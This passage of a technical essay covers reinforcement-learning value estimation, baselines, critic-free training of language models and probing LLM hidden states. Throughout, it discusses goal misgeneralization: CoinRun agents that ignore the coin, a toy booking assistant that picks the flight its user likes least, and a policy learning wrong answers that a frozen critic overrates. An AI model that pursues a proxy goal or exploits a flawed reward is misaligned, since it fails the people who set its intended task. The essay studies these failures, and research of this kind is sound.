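This gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the step from cell 3 to cell 4, and 10 for the step into cell 5, where nothing follows. It gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0 for the step left from cell 3 into cell 2, where the coin now lies. The table therefore corresponds to a reward for reaching the right-hand end and none for reaching the coin's new position. This describes the goal the agent appears to pursue, but working it out required several Q-values and knowledge of where each step leads.

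The calculation also turns errors in the Q-values into false rewards. If both Q-values in cell 4 were 2 too high, the formula would give a penalty for entering the cell and a bonus for leaving it, and an observer could not distinguish these from potential shaping. In a network with noisy values for thousands of screens, the recovered rewards would contain many such false rewards.

The problem disappears when no later decisions follow. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the one with the highest score. In both training examples the customer had chosen the only non-stop flight, so her choices revealed little about the other two features. The assistant happened to learn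 weights that favored expensive night flights, then booked the flight she would have liked least. It acted on its learned scores and still pursued the wrong goal. Because each weight belongs to a single feature, anyone who read the three weights could have found the mistake before the booking.

### The missing experiment

The corridor shows that a value-based agent can misgeneralize its goal, but not how often such agents do so compared with actor-critic agents. No published experiment appears to measure this. Langosco and colleagues used PPO in all their environments. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun result and added two gridworlds, but trained these agents with V-MPO, another on-policy method whose network has separate policy and value outputs.

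Their CoinRun protocol would suit the comparison well. They trained each agent with the coin at a random position in the last part of the level, and varied how large that part was. Agents that had only seen the coin at the very end usually ignored a coin in the middle. Agents that had seen it anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agents that had ignored it scored almost the same as before, so they had apparently been hitting some coins by accident on their way to the end.

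The missing experiment would run this protocol with a DQN-type agent and a PPO agent, using the same levels and image-processing layers. It would measure how often each agent passes the coin and reaches the end of the level, and how much the coin's position must vary before each agent goes for the coin instead. It would also record the DQN-type agent's highest Q-value and the PPO critic's estimate. If the highest Q-value stays high after the agent passes the coin, it follows the end of the level. The PPO critic's estimate might drop at that point while the actor keeps running. Erasing the coin from the screen would test whether the estimates and actions depend on it at all.

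The comparison would have to separate wrong goals from weak skills. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) note in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that value-based methods have made little progress on unseen environments compared with methods that learn a policy. A DQN agent that runs into an enemy on a new level may therefore lack skill, so the collision doesn't show what its goal is. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for example after a little extra training. To apply it, researchers could briefly train both agents with the coin in varied positions and discard any that still failed to collect it.

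Poor exploration can also make an agent look as if it has learned the wrong goal. Jiang and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents on a 5-by-5 grid, always starting from the same corner, then tested them from a different corner with the goal in the same place. Agents using ε-greedy exploration quickly learned the best route from the training corner but did badly from the new one. Agents that received a bonus for trying neglected actions reliably found the best route from both. The ε-greedy agents had learned from the right reward, but their value estimates were poor for squares they had rarely visited.

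Standard CoinRun always puts the coin at the end of the level, so more exploration would not separate the two. Both types of agent would probably run past a coin placed in the middle, though perhaps at different rates. A Q-network has to predict returns as well as rank actions, and Garcin and colleagues found that critics' features carry more information about the particular training level than actors' features do. If the same holds for Q-networks, a DQN agent might fail more often on new levels because it navigates them poorly, which would make it look less prone to goal misgeneralization than it is.

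## Policy-gradient agents with no critic

A researcher can watch a DQN agent's highest Q-value as the agent runs past the coin, but an agent trained by pure policy gradient outputs only action probabilities. Its training compares rewards with a baseline, which is often a value estimate. That estimate can be badly wrong without changing what the agent learns on average, and the trained agent does not need it.

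### The REINFORCE update

Take an agent that makes a single choice and receives a reward r(a) for action a. Its expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over the actions. To improve, the agent needs the gradient of J with respect to the weights θ of its policy:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The agent cannot compute this sum, because it sees the reward only for the action it takes. The identity ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ln π(a), which comes from the derivative of the logarithm, gets round the problem:

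∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a)

This is the average of r(a) ∇ln π(a) over actions drawn from the policy itself. A single sampled action therefore gives an estimate that is right on average, and REINFORCE moves the weights along it:

θ ← θ + α r(a) ∇ln π(a)

The vector ∇ln π(a) points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward and the learning rate α set how far the weights move.

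The probability of a multi-step episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so the agent needs no model of its environment. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so each action's term uses only G, the return from that step onwards.

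Suppose an untrained agent in the original corridor goes left from cell 3 and then right three times. It reaches the coin on its fourth step, so the return from the step left is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Because this return is positive, the update makes going left from cell 3 more likely. The agent can still learn, since episodes that go straight to the coin return 9 and produce a stronger update toward going right, but it has to average over many episodes before it clearly favors going right. Subtracting a baseline of 9 turns the 7.29 into −1.71, so the update makes going left less likely.

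### Why a baseline changes nothing on average

With a baseline b(s), the update uses G − b(s) instead of G. On average, the subtracted part contributes

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ln π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇[Σ π(a|s)] = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The baseline b(s) comes out of the sum because it is the same for every action, and the gradient of the remaining sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The only condition is that b(s) must not depend on the action, so it can be zero, random or far from any return the agent could collect.

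Williams's original rule leaves the choice of baseline open. The name REINFORCE is a loose acronym of its formula: reward increment = nonnegative factor × offset reinforcement × characteristic eligibility, where the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline and the eligibility is ∇ln π. He suggested a running average of past rewards as one possible baseline and reported a general belief that comparing rewards with such an average helps. But he acknowledged that his analysis gave no basis for choosing between baselines, because it describes the average update, which is the same for all of them.

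A bandit, a task that ends after one choice, shows what the baseline does change. Action A gives a reward of 10 and action B a reward of 8. The policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each action, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logits start equal, so each action has probability 0.5. For the logit of A, ∇ln π is 0.5 if the agent takes A and −0.5 if it takes B. With baseline b, the sampled gradient is therefore 0.5(10 − b) after A and −0.5(8 − b) after B.

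| Baseline | Gradient after A | Gradient after B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 20.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −45 | 46 | 0.5 | 2070.25 |

Suppose a softmax policy chooses equally often between action A, which has a reward of 10, and action B, which has a reward of 8. With a baseline of 9, every sample gives the exact gradient. With a baseline of 100, each update makes the agent less likely to repeat the action it just took. A sample of B adds 46 to the gradient for A's preference and a sample of A subtracts 45, so only the small difference between them favors A. Reducing the standard error of the averaged gradient to the size of the gradient itself takes 81 samples with a baseline of 0 and 8,281 with a baseline of 100.

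The baseline of 100 is far too high as a value estimate, because no action gives a reward above 10. The average update still favors A. Such a poor baseline can add enough noise to ruin a training run, especially with a high learning rate, but the actor's update doesn't move the baseline toward the true value or the behavior toward the baseline. A learned baseline stays close to the real returns because of its own training loss.

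Even the baseline that gives the least noisy gradient need not be an accurate value estimate. Suppose the agent has learned to take A with probability 0.9. The true value of its position is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, but a baseline of 8.2 removes all the noise, because the gradient is then 0.1 × (10 − 8.2) = 0.18 after A and −0.9 × (8 − 8.2) = 0.18 after B.

### When the estimate replaces part of the return

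A learned baseline is usually a network that predicts the return from the current state. The policy update only subtracts this prediction from the return the agent received. With a critic that bootstraps, the update also replaces later rewards with the critic's value for a later state. The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not cover this replacement, because the later state depends on the action.

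A critic that overestimated the value of cell 2 of the corridor could push the actor away from the coin in this way. Taking more samples only makes the agent learn the wrong choice more reliably, because the error is in the average update.

Generalized advantage estimation, which most PPO agents use, has a parameter λ that controls how much the update bootstraps. At λ = 1, the advantage is just the real return minus the baseline, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. *T1* (2026), a method for training language models to work in a computer terminal, uses this setting. It trains a separate critic as large as the policy, but the critic's estimates never enter the return. The actor also receives values computed before the critic's latest update, so they cannot depend on the actions they help evaluate.

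The same condition lets some designers show the critic information the policy never sees, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem. Wei and colleagues note that this adds no bias as long as the hidden information is independent of the current action, given the state.

### Language models without a value network

When a language model learns by reinforcement, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. According to *Le Critique* (2026), early systems trained on human feedback used PPO with a critic, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that a critic about as large as the policy uses a lot of memory and computation, and that a reward on the last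 token alone makes it hard to learn a value that is accurate at every token.

A cheaper baseline comes from sampling several answers to the same question and averaging their rewards. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a method of this kind called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). With k answers, it gives answer i the advantage

rᵢ − (average reward of the other k − 1 answers)

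Leaving out the answer's own reward matters because that reward depends on the action being judged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving it out keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues also treated the whole answer as one action, since only the model's own tokens change the text and no meaningful reward arrives before the answer is complete.

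"Back to Basics" tested RLOO on models of about seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a summarization task, GPT-4 preferred the RLOO model's output to the reference summary in 77.9% of cases, compared with 67.6% for PPO. The gap was much wider on a dialogue task, at 64.1% to 32.0%, but the PPO model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens and the RLOO model's 60.6, so part of the gap may come from a PPO run that had collapsed into very short replies. The paper's test of λ better isolates the effect of bootstrapping. The more PPO relied on its critic's later estimates, the lower the reward it reached, and λ = 1 did best. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient is less noisy than in a game learned from scratch, and reducing the noise isn't worth the added bias.

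*DeepSeekMath* introduced the method that became standard, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer's own reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

The mathematics model trained with 64 answers per question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same method for the company's large general-purpose model.

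### One question, four answers

Suppose a model answers a question four times, and a checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If only one answer is correct, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | RLOO | Reward minus group average | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

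Each value in the RLOO column is exactly 4/3 of the value in the next column. Including an answer's own reward in the average breaks the condition in the proof, but with four answers it only shrinks the expected gradient to three quarters of its true size, without changing its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward differences. If a reward model had scored the four answers 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, GRPO would still give the first an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so a trivial difference would affect the policy update as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. Wei and colleagues observed that this division can give too much weight to uninformative groups, particularly when rewards are continuous, and for their control tasks they focused on Dr. GRPO, a variant without it. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage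 would be zero and the group would add nothing to the policy gradient.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a wrong step and a later correction, the update reinforces both, and only other samples can show which step helped.

The 0.25 is a rough value estimate, since it approximates the model's chance of answering this question correctly. But only the training program uses it, and only for one update. The finished model has no output that reproduces it, so the intervention test has nothing to replace. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that training without a critic still sends a value-like signal backwards through the actor's own network.

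### Which training recipes keep a critic

Published recipes for reasoning models now usually omit the critic. *S3AC* (2026) describes critic-free training as widely used and cites 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi, although it proposes a critic-based method.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance kept the critic in *VAPO*. They argued that a value network can generalize across samples and can credit individual tokens, which matters when one subtle error spoils a long chain of reasoning. Their plain PPO baseline scored 5 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained with GRPO scored 47. Bootstrapping was part of the problem. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier, so the critic's estimates dominate the update. VAPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change,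 uses the full return as the critic's target, and moves λ closer to 1 for longer answers. These and four other changes raised the score to 60, but it fell to 11 without the critic's early training.

Two newer training recipes for agents that take many steps also use critics. *T1* uses the terminal critic described earlier, and the KwaiKAT Team (2026) trains a coding agent with PPO and a critic in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, which lists sparse rewards and coarse credit assignment among the obstacles to training on long tasks. It is less clear whether critics provide finer credit, since *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics for language models can distinguish one answer from another but fail to track how value changes within a single answer.

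Wei and colleagues offer the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They separate two ways in which an estimated gradient can miss the true one. Its average may point in the wrong direction, which they measure by a cosine c between 0 and 1 for a useful estimator, and individual batches may scatter around that average, which they measure by a noise scale ν. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about

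c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches shrink the noise term but cannot raise the result above c. A bad baseline raises ν, and a bad bootstrapping critic lowers c. In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At 100 episodes per batch, the result is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 1,500 episodes, and at 10,000 the result is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO.

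The experiments broadly followed this pattern, with PPO generally leading at small batch sizes. In mathematics, GRPO beat the most heavily bootstrapped PPO from 1,024 answers per update and tied with the less bootstrapped versions. With terminal agents, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch tested, and that comparison used one training run per setting. On a simulated running robot with 200-step episodes, the two less bootstrapped versions of PPO still led at 65,536 episodes. Critics were therefore worth using mainly when computing budgets were small. The language models had only three and four billion parameters, and the PPO critics received hidden information such as reference answers, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to critics without such information.

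These choices affect training, but once deployed, a language model trained with any of these recipes normally samples its next token from the policy alone. A critic's errors can matter far more during training if the critic supplies the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes the critic, and continues training the policy with the critic's calibrated value as its only reward. If that critic overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to produce it.

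## Inferring values from a policy that outputs none

Under some training objectives, an observer can recover part of a value function by taking the logarithms of the action probabilities of an agent without a critic. The rest is missing from the output, although the network may still compute it internally.

### From probabilities to advantages

When a training objective includes an entropy bonus, as PPO's does, the weight of the bonus is the temperature τ, the inverse of β in the softmax formula. Soft Q-values and V-values count future bonuses as well as future rewards, and the soft V of a state follows from its soft Q-values:

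V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), summed over all actions a

The policy that maximizes rewards plus bonuses is a softmax over the soft Q-values. Taking its logarithm gives

ln π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

The log-probability of an action is therefore its soft advantage divided by the temperature. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive a more general version in which the agent is penalized for departing from a fixed reference policy. In that version, the log-probability is replaced by the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for the action to the reference policy's.

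Suppose the soft Q-values in cell 3 of the original corridor are 9 for right and 7.29 for left, with τ = 1. Then V(3) = ln(e⁹ + e^7.29) = 9.166, and the policy goes right with probability exp(9 − 9.166) = 0.847. An observer who sees only the probabilities can compute ln 0.847 = −0.166 and ln 0.153 = −1.876, which differ by 1.71, the gap between the two Q-values. The observer can't recover the Q-values themselves, because adding the same constant to both would leave the probabilities unchanged.

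The values 9 and 7.29 are the corridor's ordinary Q-values, used here for convenience. An agent trained with this bonus would have soft Q-values of 9.18 and 7.98, because it also collects bonuses on the way to the coin, and more of them on the longer route. It would go right with probability 0.77, and the observer would recover a gap of 1.20. Anyone who attributed that gap to coin reward alone would underestimate how much discounted coin reward the agent loses by going left.

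Schulman and colleagues also show that the link holds during training. If we write Q as V plus τ times the log-probability ratio, the gradient of the Q-learning error splits into a policy-gradient term and a term that trains V. The Q-values 9 and 7.29 therefore carry the same information as a policy that goes right with probability 0.847 and a V of 9.166. Training without a critic produces only the policy, not V. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) adds that the two methods reach the same result in expectation and when training continues to the optimum.

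### When the calculation fails

An observer can take the logarithm of any action probability above zero, but the result is not always an advantage. In the earlier example, action A has a reward of 10 and action B has a reward of 8. With an entropy bonus and τ = 1, training widens the gap between the two logits until it reaches 2, the difference in reward. Plain REINFORCE has no entropy bonus, so the gap keeps growing past 2 and later past 5, though ever more slowly. Its size then depends on how long the agent trained, so an observer can't read it as an advantage.

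The observer also has to know the temperature. If τ had been 2, the same probabilities in cell 3 would imply a gap of 3.42. At τ = 0.1, an agent with the original Q-values would go left about once in 27 million visits, too rarely to measure the gap by watching it. Reading the logits from the network avoids the wait, but training hardly constrains the logit of an action that the agent almost never tries.

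Finally, the state has to resemble those the agent trained on. After the coin moves to cell 2, a policy that depends only on the agent's position still yields an advantage of 1.71 for right over left in cell 3, but left is now better by 1.9 under the true optimal values.

A test on language models suggests that these conditions matter. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) had three models solve mathematics problems one paragraph at a time, generating four candidates for each paragraph and keeping the one with the highest score. One scoring method subtracted the base model's log-probability from that of the model after reinforcement learning. The formula treats this difference as a scaled advantage when the base model is the reference policy. The method averaged 63.5% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for choosing candidates at random. Xu and colleagues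 used it only as a baseline for their own method, and the models may not have reached the optimum the formula assumes.

### What stays hidden about the reward

Even perfectly recovered advantages do not determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy with a known temperature determines the reward function only up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which can add reward for leaving cell 3 and subtract reward for entering it.

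Potential shaping can remove the coin from the reward. Any policy π that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward function r(s,a) = τ ln π(a|s), which penalizes actions more the less likely π makes them. In cell 3, this reward is −0.17 for going right and −1.88 for going left, with no separate term for the coin. If π is also soft-optimal for the coin reward, the two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, and an observer cannot distinguish them by watching behavior in the training corridor.

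The other change applies when an action has a random outcome. Suppose the floor of cell 4 is slippery, so that a step right reaches the coin 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The policy depends only on the average reward for the step, and several reward functions share the same average:

| Reward for reaching the coin | Reward for slipping | Average on the slippery floor | Average on a dry floor |
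|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 40 | 8 | 0 |

An agent trained on the slippery floor behaves identically under all three, but the three disagree once the floor is dry. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits all the training behavior can have any average value. The proof depends on the reward being able to vary with where the action leads, as it does in the table.

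A policy that always takes the best action reveals even less, because it is consistent with every reward function that makes the same actions optimal. In the original corridor, always going right is optimal whether the coin is worth 10 or 1,000, and it can remain optimal if each step also carries a small penalty. Skalse and colleagues suggest that watching an agent in several environments could narrow the possibilities.

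### Measuring preferences in new mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents in many new environments. They wanted to predict the agents' behavior and did not try to recover a reward function. They used PPO to train the agents in randomly generated mazes, where each agent had to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and another 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second goal. PPO trains a critic, but Brown and Young looked only at where the agents went.

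They then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on. For each agent they fitted one score per object, using the rule

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The rule is a softmax over two scores with a temperature of 1. If an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the rule predicts that it prefers A to C 88% of the time.

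Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in training had pushed the agents toward consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. The measure counts only the direction of a preference, so a predicted 51% chance of choosing an object counts as correct even if the agent chose it 99% of the time. The scores summarize behavior and need not correspond to any quantity inside the network.

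Shape usually influenced the preferences more than color did, and features that an agent had learned to pursue in the first stage kept their value after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a goal raises those features until the total reaches a fixed level. If this level is 4, all features are equally easy to learn and their values start at zero, an agent that trains on a red cross ends up with red at 2 and cross at 2. If it then trains on a black cross, it already values that object at 2, so black and cross each rise by only 1, leaving black at 1, cross at 3 and red at 2. The agent now prefers a red ring to a black ring, even though its latest training rewarded only a black object.

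The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting another. It uses 10 numbers per agent and 57 settings shared by all agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Each agent had a single random seed, and all used PPO and the same type of network. It is still unknown whether value-based agents keep their earlier preferences in the same way, and Brown and Young name DQN-type agents as an important next test.

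### Value estimates inside language models

A language model has no value output, but its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, might contain an estimate of future reward. Researchers often look for one with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose its next token. To find out whether it does, researchers have to apply the intervention test to the hidden states.

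*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a value estimator on the policy's hidden states and uses its estimates as a baseline during reinforcement learning. The method only decodes value information from those states, so the policy could still generate text without using it.

Xu and colleagues went further. They first used probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using only the hidden state at the end of the question. The probes scored an average of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so 0.5 is chance. Question length alone scored 0.62. The probes worked about as well when they read fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, a subset that Xu and colleagues call value neurons.

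Xu and colleagues then set 1% of one layer's activations to zero in a seven-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the value neurons cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while zeroing random ones left it at 74.6%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, and zeroing those could damage the model for other reasons. A drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that the model was using a value estimate, because the probes estimate the value of the whole state, while the choice depends only on differences between actions.

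Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a game in which two successive choices of left or right led to a reward. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the earlier rounds in its prompt. Q-learning described its choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards. The researchers then broke its hidden states into simpler features and found one that tracked the size and sign of the correction in Q-learning, with a correlation of 0.58. Switching this feature off made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learning agent. Setting it to a strongly negative value weakened the match between later features and Q-values. This is good evidence that Llama used value-like quantities to learn within the game, but it does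 not show that reinforcement learning on the weights leaves a similar estimate behind.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest control over choices. The researchers offered two models pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose to complete, and fitted a score to each task. Their probes predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. They then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99 as the steering strength went from negative to positive, while a random direction had no effect. In Qwen, the same methods produced no comparable change, even though the probe predicted better.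 Because the scores came from the models' choices, they measure preference between tasks, which may differ from expected reward.

Other steering experiments have had weaker results. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe could identify which of two actions in a game had the better payoff, but steering along that direction shifted the models' choices only weakly, and only in some kinds of game. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make correct answers more likely, and none worked consistently on new questions. One, trained with REINFORCE, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction in a very small test of 12 new tasks.

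A steering test can fail even when a model uses the information, because the direction that best reveals a quantity may be the wrong one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the best directions for probing and steering, using truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. Qwen might therefore still use its preferences along a direction that Gilg and colleagues did not test.

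## Actor-critic agents whose critic is not used when acting

An actor-critic agent's critic outputs a value estimate at every step, so researchers can get one without probing hidden states. In A2C and PPO, two widely used on-policy designs, the deployed agent does not use this estimate. The critic influences the policy during training, but only in a limited way, so the actor and critic can learn to follow different features of the environment.

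### One round of training

A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is the simpler of the two. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced the original version in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In that version, several copies of the agent played at the same time and each updated the shared weights on its own schedule. A2C instead waits for all the copies and makes one joint update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that waiting did not hurt performance.

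In each round the actor plays for a fixed number of steps, often stopping in the middle of an episode. The training program then has to give every action an advantage without having seen how the episode ends. It starts from the one-step advantage used earlier for the corridor, which researchers call the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the critic's values are exactly right for the current policy, δ equals the action's advantage on average. If they are wrong, so is δ. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyzed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, dilutes the error by adding the δ's of later steps:

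advantage at step t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0 only the first term remains, and λ = 1 gives the return minus the baseline, as before.

Suppose that early in training, in the original corridor, a critic outputs 7, 6 and 5 for cells 2, 3 and 4. The optimal values are 8.1, 9 and 10, so this critic has the order backwards. In one episode the agent goes right from cell 3 and reaches the coin in two steps. In another it goes left first and then right three times. The first step of each episode gets these advantages:

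| λ | Right from cell 3 | Left from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 2.78 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.29 |

At λ = 0 the update pushes the actor away from the coin, because it relies only on the critic's value estimates for the neighboring cells. At λ = 0.95 the real reward at the end of the episode outweighs the bad estimates. Schulman and colleagues show that a λ below 1 biases the update only when the critic is inaccurate.

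The critic's training target is its old estimate plus the same advantage. For cell 3 with λ = 0.95, the direct episode gives a target of 6 + 2.78 = 8.78 and the detour gives 6.96. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its output and the target, so it learns an average of the two, weighted by how often the agent takes each route. The critic estimates the value of the current policy, including detours, so its target drifts whenever the actor changes, a problem that *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes.

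### The clipped loss

A2C uses each batch of experience for one update and then throws it away. PPO goes over the same batch several times, which would normally push the policy too far, so it limits how much each sample can change the policy. Let ρ be the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

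The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If the agent went right from cell 3 with probability 0.5 and the step earned an advantage of 2.78, this sample raises that probability until it reaches 0.6, where ρ is 1.2 and the expression goes flat. If other samples have lowered the probability to 0.35, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so this sample still raises the probability. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

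The critic's value estimate enters this loss only through the advantage, which the training program computes beforehand and holds fixed. The advantage's sign determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how much that sample counts relative to the others in the batch. The deployed agent does not use the advantage and draws its action from π(a|s) alone.

### Where training makes the two agree

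The critic's estimate for the current state works as a baseline, so it cancels on average. The actor's average update therefore depends on the critic only through its values for later states, in particular on whether one action leads to higher-valued states than another. Schulman and colleagues (2015) interpret the temporal-difference error as the reward after potential shaping, with the critic's value function as the potential. Generalized advantage estimation then sums these shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. A good critic turns a distant reward into an immediate signal, such as the −1.71 for a step left from cell 3.

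How much the actor relies on the critic during training depends on the settings. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. As in the language-model example, this λ gives a reward 100 steps away almost no direct weight in the advantage. So for most of a long level, the actor learned about the coin almost entirely through the critic. This dependence is a reason to expect the two networks to learn the same goal.

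But training links the actor and critic only through the states the agent has visited. Both losses are averages over recorded steps, so a state that never occurs in training contributes to neither. PPO's objective also has no term that compares the actor's choice with the critic's ranking of states. The two agree on familiar states because each has been fitted to the same experience, but they extrapolate separately to unfamiliar ones.

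The actor and critic also have different things to learn. In the corridor, the actor can be optimal by outputting "right" in every cell, without any information about its position. The critic has to output 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, so it needs some feature that indicates how close the end is, such as the wall coming into view. "Go right" and "near the wall is good" both solve their training problems perfectly, so further training on the same levels would not correct either. This fits Garcin and colleagues' finding that a critic with its own network carries more information about the particular level than the actor does.

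*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the actor's half of this argument. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such levels provide no training signal against the proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training only guarantees a policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If no more than 2% of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the goal, at least one policy that meets this standard will pursue the proxy wherever the two conflict. The theorem does not establish whether training finds such a policy. In CoinRun it mostly doesn't. Langosco and colleagues report that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

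### How well critics forecast returns

Critics can be inaccurate even in ordinary situations. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents with PPO and a related method on simulated robots, then compared the critic's output with its training target and with the return the agent actually obtained. On fresh data from the same agents, the critics matched their targets closely but were off by about 50% from the true value.

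The critics were still useful, since agents trained with no baseline earned almost ten times less reward. But Ilyas and colleagues fitted a near-exact value function to five million recorded steps, and it reduced the noise in the gradient far more than the agents' own critics did. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) describe the same weakness, with value networks getting stuck in local optima, and try to free them by searching among randomly perturbed copies.

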